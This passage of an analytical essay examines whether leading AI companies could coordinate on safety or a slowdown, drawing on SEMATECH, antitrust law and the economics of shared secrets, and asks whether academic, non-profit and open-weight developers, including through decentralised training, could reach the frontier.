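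The United States had not started such a project by late 2026. Its Genesis Mission sounds similar but is a program for the Department of Energy and other science agencies to adopt AI. Representatives of 24 technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, met officials about it in December 2025 (Long, 2025, *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives*). In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test their most advanced models before release (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*). Those tests let officials learn about each company's models early but do not let the companies see each other's work.

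### What chipmakers shared at SEMATECH

Fourteen American chipmakers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded a research consortium called SEMATECH in 1987, after Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in world chip sales. It had a factory in Austin, Texas. Members paid about 1 percent of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million, and lent engineers to the consortium. The Department of Defense paid roughly half of the budget of about $200 million a year.

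SEMATECH's members originally planned to develop better manufacturing processes together. But a chipmaker's process was among its most valuable secrets, and most members did not want to teach it to competitors. IBM and AT&T contributed older designs that helped get the factory running. Within a few years, SEMATECH was concentrating on the companies that made manufacturing equipment. Members could safely agree on what they needed from these suppliers, test new machines together and pay to improve them, while each kept secret how it used the machines.

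At first, SEMATECH required suppliers that took its money to offer the resulting machines to members before selling them to anyone else. Outsiders complained, and Cypress Semiconductor, a smaller chipmaker that had refused to join, was a prominent critic. SEMATECH later relaxed the rule. Three members left in the early 1990s.

The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that membership in the consortium reduced companies' own research spending by about 9 percent, or roughly $300 million a year in all. They took this as a sign that members were duplicating less of each other's work. In the same year, Albert Link, David Teece and William Finan asked members about a sample of projects and concluded that the benefits exceeded the costs, though members had an interest in defending a consortium they had paid for.

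American chipmakers regained the lead in world sales by 1993, but it is hard to tell how much SEMATECH contributed. The United States had also made a trade agreement with Japan in 1986, South Korean companies were taking memory-chip sales from Japanese ones, and demand was growing for microprocessors, where Intel was strong.

SEMATECH's experience suggests that competitors will share work on things they all buy or need, but not the knowledge they compete on. AI companies could probably cooperate this way on secure data centres, chips that keep weights encrypted, and tests for dangerous abilities. Training recipes and data are closer to the manufacturing processes that SEMATECH's members kept to themselves. SEMATECH also had a government willing to pay half the costs and a foreign rival that had already taken the lead, while American AI companies are still ahead.

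### Competition law favours shared research over a shared slowdown

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

A law Congress passed in 1984, three years before SEMATECH began, requires courts to judge joint research under the more lenient rule of reason. Under the same law, partners that notify the government and later lose in court pay only for the damage they caused, instead of the usual three times that amount.

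Firms can also exchange warnings about attackers with fairly little legal risk. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that sharing information about cybersecurity was unlikely to break the law. But they made an exception for information that might reveal business details or affect prices, and FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, says this exception has made AI companies cautious about cooperating against distillation. An account of a distillation campaign can reveal how much a customer bought and what it paid. In July 2026 Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026).

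An agreement to slow down is much riskier, because competitors would be jointly deciding to give customers less than they could. A safety motive might not make the agreement lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, despite the society's argument that low bids led to unsafe work. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of competition experts, cited this case as a reason to doubt that courts could weigh safety benefits against harm to competition. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had warned in June that the law might prevent even a coordinated and verified pause.

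Soon after the September announcements, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating the pace would need a legal waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The consumers will have to prove an actual agreement, because it is not illegal for a company to announce a plan and for its competitors to copy it independently.

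Amodei had asked for only a narrow waiver covering safety discussions. AI companies then approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as digging a moat against competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also doubted the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). He is a vice chair of the White House task force that oversees the accord, so the companies need his confidence.

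The suspicion is reasonable, because a rule that slows everyone down protects whoever is ahead. Almost all the Chamber's experts opposed a special exemption, and one noted that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that suppress competition. But many wanted clearer guidance from officials. A company can already describe a plan to the Department of Justice and ask whether the department would object, though a favourable answer wouldn't stop consumers from suing. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

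European law gives companies less certainty in advance. The European Commission stopped approving individual agreements in 2004, so companies have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal. A waiver from the US government would not protect them in Europe.

### The reward for holding back

Suppose the law allowed companies to pool their methods, and three equally advanced companies each had a different secret worth two months of progress. If they shared all three, each company's lead over an outsider with none of the secrets would grow from two months to six. But if one company took the other two secrets and hid its own, its partners would have only four months' worth of progress, and it would lead them by two months.

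The partners would struggle to notice if the third company withheld a discovery, because they don't know what it has discovered. Inspectors can count chips in a data centre much more easily than they can prove that a researcher has withheld an idea. A company could also meet its obligations by sharing methods it no longer needs, much as IBM and AT&T gave SEMATECH their older designs. Repeated exchange discourages this, because the partners will eventually stop sharing with a company that never contributes anything useful. The threat of being cut off is weaker if a company thinks one more breakthrough will put it permanently ahead.

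AI companies also have little reason to trust each other. xAI and Apple have each sued OpenAI over trade secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing to go public, though OpenAI postponed its offering while it works on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Investors will pay more for a company that looks likely to win than for one that has promised to share its best ideas.

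Competition with China gives American companies a shared reason to stop distillation and theft, and gives the government a reason to help them. But it also makes a slowdown harder to accept, because the White House does not want to lose the American lead. The delay caused by strong security could be a more dependable reason to coordinate, because no company wants to bear it alone. Regulation would also make coordination more dependable, because a legal requirement for SL4 security, for instance, would spare companies from having to trust each other's promises.

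### Keeping a secret in a group

When several companies share a secret, fewer rivals lack it but more people can give it away. If each company independently has a chance p of leaking the secret in a year, the chance that at least one of n companies leaks it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Companies that know the secret | Each has a 10% chance of leaking it | Each has a 20% chance of leaking it |
|---|---|---|
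| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 27% | 49% |
| 6 | 47% | 74% |

The least secure company in a group matters most, because a thief can choose where to break in. If two companies each have a 10 percent chance of losing the secret and a third has a 40 percent chance, the chance that at least one loses it is 51 percent. A group that shares methods therefore needs common security standards, and a careful company might reasonably refuse to share until the others meet them.

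But the table overstates the risk of sharing, because much of the knowledge that leaves a leading AI company goes to another leading company. If both are in the cluster, the leak does no harm, since the recipient already has the secret. Suppose a company working alone has a 20 percent chance of losing a secret, and half of that risk comes from staff joining two rivals. If the three companies form a cluster, each has only a 10 percent chance of leaking to an outsider. The group's total risk is then 27 percent, not much more than the 20 percent the company faced alone.

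Each member gives up its advantage over the other members. A company that is clearly ahead has the most to lose, so it will probably refuse to join or demand something in return, such as money or chips. Companies that are about level and have different strengths gain more from pooling what they know. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are close to that position now, but Arrow's paradox applies here too, because none of them can know how useful the others' secrets are before seeing them.

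### How long a cluster could afford to slow down

A cluster that only sets rules doesn't have to share any methods, but it still depends on containment. If its members slow down while everyone else continues at the old pace, the outsiders gain on them every month. A lead of L months lasts for

L / (share by which the cluster reduces its pace)

months. With the seven-month average lead that Epoch AI found over Chinese models, the cluster could slow down by a tenth for 70 months before outsiders caught up. It could halve its pace for 14 months, or stop completely for seven. Amodei argued that slowing from an extremely fast pace to a somewhat fast one would give up "relatively little strategic advantage". That is plausible for a small reduction but not for a long period at half speed.

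Outsiders that depend on distilling the cluster's models would slow down too, which would give the cluster more time. Outsiders with enough chips and methods of their own could speed up, especially once their AI did more of their research. Amazon and Microsoft could also upset the plan, since neither American company has signed the accord and both have the computing power to train large models. A cluster could probably stay ahead during a modest slowdown if it included most of the well-equipped companies and kept its methods from the rest. To stop for longer than its lead lasts, it would also need an agreement with China.

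## Whether a distributed academic and open community could lead

If the leading companies slowed down, some of the outsiders catching up would be developers who publish their work. These developers, often described as one open community, fall into three groups with very different resources. University researchers mostly produce papers and small models. Non-profit and public projects, such as the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, train larger models and publish everything needed to rebuild them, including the data and code. Companies such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek publish their models' weights but not the training data.

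Companies make by far the strongest open models. On the index that Raschka used, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points on 3 December 2026, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 and Amazon's Ergo had 323. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its data. The community can therefore use and modify the best open models but could not have built them.

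### How universities lost the lead

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto used two graphics cards and less than a week of training to build AlexNet, the image classifier that started the current AI boom. Universities produced more notable models than companies did until 2014, according to *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024). In 2023 companies produced 51 notable models and universities produced 15.

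By 2025 universities were producing almost no notable AI models on their own. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models that year, of which 87 came from companies, five from companies and universities together, two from other organisations and one from a university alone. Epoch AI picks these models by hand, so the exact numbers depend on its judgement, but no reasonable selection would put universities back ahead of companies. Only four of the 95 were released with open-source training code.

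Universities cannot afford the hardware needed to train frontier models. Klyman and colleagues reported in 2024 that academics who had any access to AI chips typically had between one and eight. Princeton announced plans to buy 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips in the same week that Meta announced plans to buy 350,000. If Princeton's chips ran for 100 days at 40 percent of their rated speed, they would perform about 10²⁴ operations. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 500 times as many.

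Researchers moved to industry for its hardware and higher pay. In 2011 new AI PhDs were equally likely to go into academia or industry, but by 2020 nearly 70 percent chose industry. The average computer science professor in the United States earned $113,000, while an AI research scientist at a company like Meta earned about $335,000.

Hiring may have started to shift toward academia. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22 percent between 2022 and 2024, and the additional graduates went into academia, according to a summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). This gives the open community more people who are free to publish, but they still have to share the same few chips.

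### Cheap ideas and expensive proof

A researcher can often test a new idea on a small model for a few hundred dollars. In 2023 researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimisation, a simpler way to train a model on people's preferences between answers. They tested it on models with up to 6 billion weights. A year later Meta used it to train Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion.

Meta had to pay for the larger test because a method that works on a small model may do nothing for a large one. If a company planned a training run of 10²⁶ operations, testing a new method at a tenth of that size would take Princeton's 300 chips more than two and a half years. A university can therefore develop and publish a good idea but leave a company to find out how much it helps at the frontier.

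The reverse problem, that some methods look useless until the model is large, is worse for universities. A university group that could afford only models as small as those in DeepSeek's first reinforcement learning trials would have had good reason to give up on the method.

### Models that outsiders can rebuild

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. It also published the training data, code, training logs and copies of the model saved at intermediate stages, so researchers can study when the model learned something and from which text. The Interconnects post *Olmo 3*, by one of the model's developers, called the larger version the best base model of its size. He argued that fully open models have to compete on performance and not just repeat what others did six to 12 months earlier.

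A month later, Ai2 improved the larger model with 21 more days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips, as Data Phoenix's *Ai2's OLMo 3.1* reported. This took about 113,000 chip-hours, roughly three-quarters of what DeepSeek reported for R1. The new version gained more than five points on AIME and more than 20 on a test of following instructions. A well-funded non-profit can thus afford reinforcement learning on a mid-sized model, but not yet a base model like those of the leading companies.

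Stanford HAI says the improved Olmo matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights, and credits careful selection and cleaning of the data alone. That gives the data work too much credit, because Ai2 also used reinforcement learning and trained on other models' outputs. Matching scores on several benchmarks doesn't make two models equally capable, either.

Switzerland has gone further with public money. In September 2025, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with up to 70 billion weights, trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. They also published the code and the means to reconstruct the training data. Apertus was never close to the frontier in ability, but a hospital or government office can inspect how its makers built it. Customers of OpenAI and Moonshot can't do this with those companies' models.

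The most ambitious attempt is Marin, a non-profit project that publishes its experiments while they run, including failed ones. In September 2026 it began training a model with 535 billion weights, 23 billion of them in use at a time, on 18 trillion tokens. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori, donated the compute. The first stage of training was due to end on 1 December.

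Marin also published a forecast of the model's score before training it. If such forecasts prove accurate, outsiders will have a public method for judging whether results from small models carry over to large ones. Companies now rely mostly on staff who have seen many training runs to make that judgement.

### Public money for computing power

Ai2 and Marin depend on gifts and grants. In August 2025, Nvidia and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, awarded Ai2 a combined $152 million for fully open models, according to Ai2's *NSF OMAI*. That was less than Google reportedly spent on computing for Gemini Ultra in 2023. Ai2's new hardware is now in use, and in October 2026 Ai2 released software for training much larger models.

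The NSF has also run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) since January 2024. It gives American researchers free access to computing power, data and models from government agencies and companies. Klyman and colleagues called the pilot an excellent start that needed far more money, and supported the CREATE AI Act, a bill to make the resource permanent. They calculated that the global AI industry invested over $340 billion in 2021, while American agencies gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research.

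Even a generous programme would be a poor fit for frontier training. A public resource has to divide its chips among many researchers' projects, while a frontier run needs tens of thousands of chips working together for months. Switzerland's centre had more than 10,000 advanced chips in 2024, and giving all of them to one language model would have meant turning away climate scientists and physicists. Universities would also have to change how they reward people, because a frontier model needs a large team and academic careers depend on individual credit.

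### Training over the internet

Another way to gather enough chips is to use chips already spread across many places. In ordinary training, thousands of chips each hold a copy of the model and work through different text. After every step they average their proposed changes to the weights, so all the copies stay the same. This averaging takes very little time within a data centre.

Training a frontier model over home internet connections would take far too long. At an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each computer would spend about eight days exchanging changes to the weights after every training step, for a model the size of DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights. Training V3 took about 235,000 steps. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the total at 5,000 years.

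DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, makes the computers communicate less often.

1. Each site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. It trains that copy on its own text for up to 500 steps without contacting the others.
3. It sends the others the total change in its weights.
4. The sites average these changes, update the shared model and start again.

If sites communicate once every 500 steps, the 5,000 years falls to ten. Sending each change as a 4-bit number instead of a 32-bit one reduces that to about 15 months. Sites can save more time by sending only the largest changes or by training while they transmit.

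But the copies diverge between exchanges, which wastes some of the work. Going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the compute by a factor of 1.5. If the same loss recurs with each further eightfold increase in sites, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

Covenant-72B, which appeared in March 2026, shows that a distributed group can train a model with 72 billion weights. About 20 participants, each with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens. Each round took about 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Covenant-72B* (2026). Anyone with the hardware could join without permission, though eight B200s cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, wrote that people would have been pleased to use the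 model in 2023 or 2024.

Covenant-72B is probably the largest model anyone has finished training this way. The table compares its training compute with that of other runs, estimated at six operations per active weight per token.

| Run | Source of the compute | Weights in use | Tokens | Operations | Grok 4 took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | About 20 sites over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,050 times as many |
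| Marin (planned) | Donated | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 200 times |
| DeepSeek V3 | Company | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 150 times |
| Apertus | Public supercomputer | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 80 times |

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* implies that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Comparing against Grok 4 may exaggerate the distance to the frontier, since Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with models that took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Those models used up to about 210 times as much training compute as Covenant-72B.

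A second approach splits the model itself, so that each computer holds only some of its layers and passes results to the next. This lets people contribute single chips that are too small to hold the whole model. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) reports an early, unfinished run of this kind with 100 billion weights. The run reached about 65 percent of the speed of a comparable data centre, according to the company that sells the technology.

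Reinforcement learning suits scattered computers better, because most of the work is generating attempts at practice tasks. Each participant downloads the latest weights and sends back only text, which is a small upload. Downloads can still be a bottleneck. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a system that issued a new 9-gigabyte version of its model every ten minutes, about as long as a typical home connection takes to download it. The company Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning on scattered computers for its INTELLECT-2 model, but trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in one place.

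Epoch AI does not expect training over the internet to catch up with the frontier this decade, though it thinks communication between computers will not be the main obstacle. The compute used for internet training has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. But networks would have to attract an enormous number of chips. At its peak, the largest volunteer computing project, which simulated proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Bitcoin, which pays its participants, has attracted around $30 billion of equipment, enough for a frontier training run.

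### What Moonshot gained by releasing Kimi K3

Running a model is much easier to spread over many sites than training one, because each site can serve its own customers. In July 2026, demand for Moonshot's Kimi K3 overwhelmed the company's computers within days, and it stopped taking new subscribers. It then released the weights, as it had promised, so other companies could run K3 on their own hardware.

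Seven companies were already selling access to K3 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about the release that day (Willison (2026)). Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko (2026) that open weights "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have built.

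Open models are heavily used. Fireworks, an American company that hosts them, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). That was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

Few individuals or universities could run K3 on their own hardware. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.56 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes 20 chips, and the typical academic has at most eight.

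When a developer releases a model's weights, the companies that host the model usually keep the money. Moonshot therefore changed its licence so that any company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million a year must reach an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. These agreements probably bring Moonshot a share of the hosts' income. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* points out that they also give the American government something to forbid, since a contract with a Chinese company is easier to block than a download.

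Moonshot has reasons to accept that risk. Its first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest, and hardly anyone in the United States knew the company until programmers began using its later open models.

Outsiders can also improve a model once they have its weights. By late November, developers had published more than 170,000 models based on Alibaba's Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), an analysis for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. American developers are part of this loop. Most of the open models with over 100 billion weights that they released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026).

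Most adaptations of open models, however, don't make the original model smarter. Many compress it, convert it to another format or tune it for a particular chip. Programmers can combine thousands of improvements in the Linux operating system, but nobody can simply combine 170,000 modified copies of Qwen. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, has to find the useful ideas and put them into its next training run. Downloads are also concentrated, with 1.5 percent of models on Hugging Face accounting for 99.2 percent of the total.

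### Who gains most from openness

An open community has several advantages. Many people can work on a problem without joining the same company, and they can learn from each other's failed experiments. A project that keeps no secrets does not have to restrict what its staff share with each other or slow its research with security checks, and nobody can damage it by leaking its methods.

But a closed company can use everything the community publishes and add what it knows privately. If both sides are equally good at using ideas, the company will always know at least as much as the community. The community can overtake it only by having more compute or by producing new ideas faster than the company can adopt them.

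A licence can't easily fix this. Moonshot can attach conditions to its weights because using them requires copying them. Copyright does not protect a published training method, and a patent on one would be hard to enforce, so OpenAI can use the method without giving anything back. Closed companies are also getting better at blocking distillation, one of the few ways knowledge has flowed back to open developers.

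The other weakness is money. Releasing a model for free earns nothing towards the next one, and a host that did not pay for the training can undercut the developer that did. Moonshot tries to solve this with K3's licence, but the licence makes the model less open. The most widely used definition of open-source software does not allow a licence to exclude a type of business, and Moonshot does not call K3 open source.

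Nvidia publishes large open models partly to sell chips, as it did with its Megatron code. Chip sales could in principle pay for an open frontier model, but that model would compete with the closed models of some of Nvidia's biggest customers.

Cloutier and colleagues are more optimistic about how quickly secrets spread. They divide the history of language models into three periods and estimate that the time open models took to match the first closed model halved from each period to the next. Three periods is a small sample, and each began with an advance by a closed company. Interconnects describes the result as "a state of perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

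### What would have to change

A public project may be able to afford a single frontier training run. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, 10²⁶ operations on H100 chips would cost about $140 million, slightly less than Ai2's award. But that price excludes the experiments behind Anthropic's methods. Without those methods, a public project would need a bigger run or its own research programme, and it would have to pay for another run every few months.

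A government could afford that if it treated an open model as infrastructure, as European countries treat CERN. It would have to reserve the chips for one project, pay enough to keep experienced staff, and give rivals the results for free. Fully open projects would also narrow the gap if extra compute stopped improving models much, but the leading companies are still finding uses for more compute.

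A company such as Moonshot could take the lead sooner than any public project. If it kept releasing its weights, everyone could use the best model in the world, but one firm would still decide how to build the next one. The firm might also stop releasing its weights once it had a lead to protect.

Open developers already lead in some areas. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started vLLM, which many companies now use to run models efficiently. Small models that run on a laptop or phone are mostly open. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 percent of Hugging Face downloads of models whose size is known. Open models also compete well on price. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 in a web design test, and its list price for output was less than a tenth of Claude's.

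The community also leads where no company sees a market. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and an app that lets East African farmers diagnose disease in cassava leaves without a phone signal. The broadcaster does not give everything away, though, because its licence keeps the recordings with the Māori communities that provided them.
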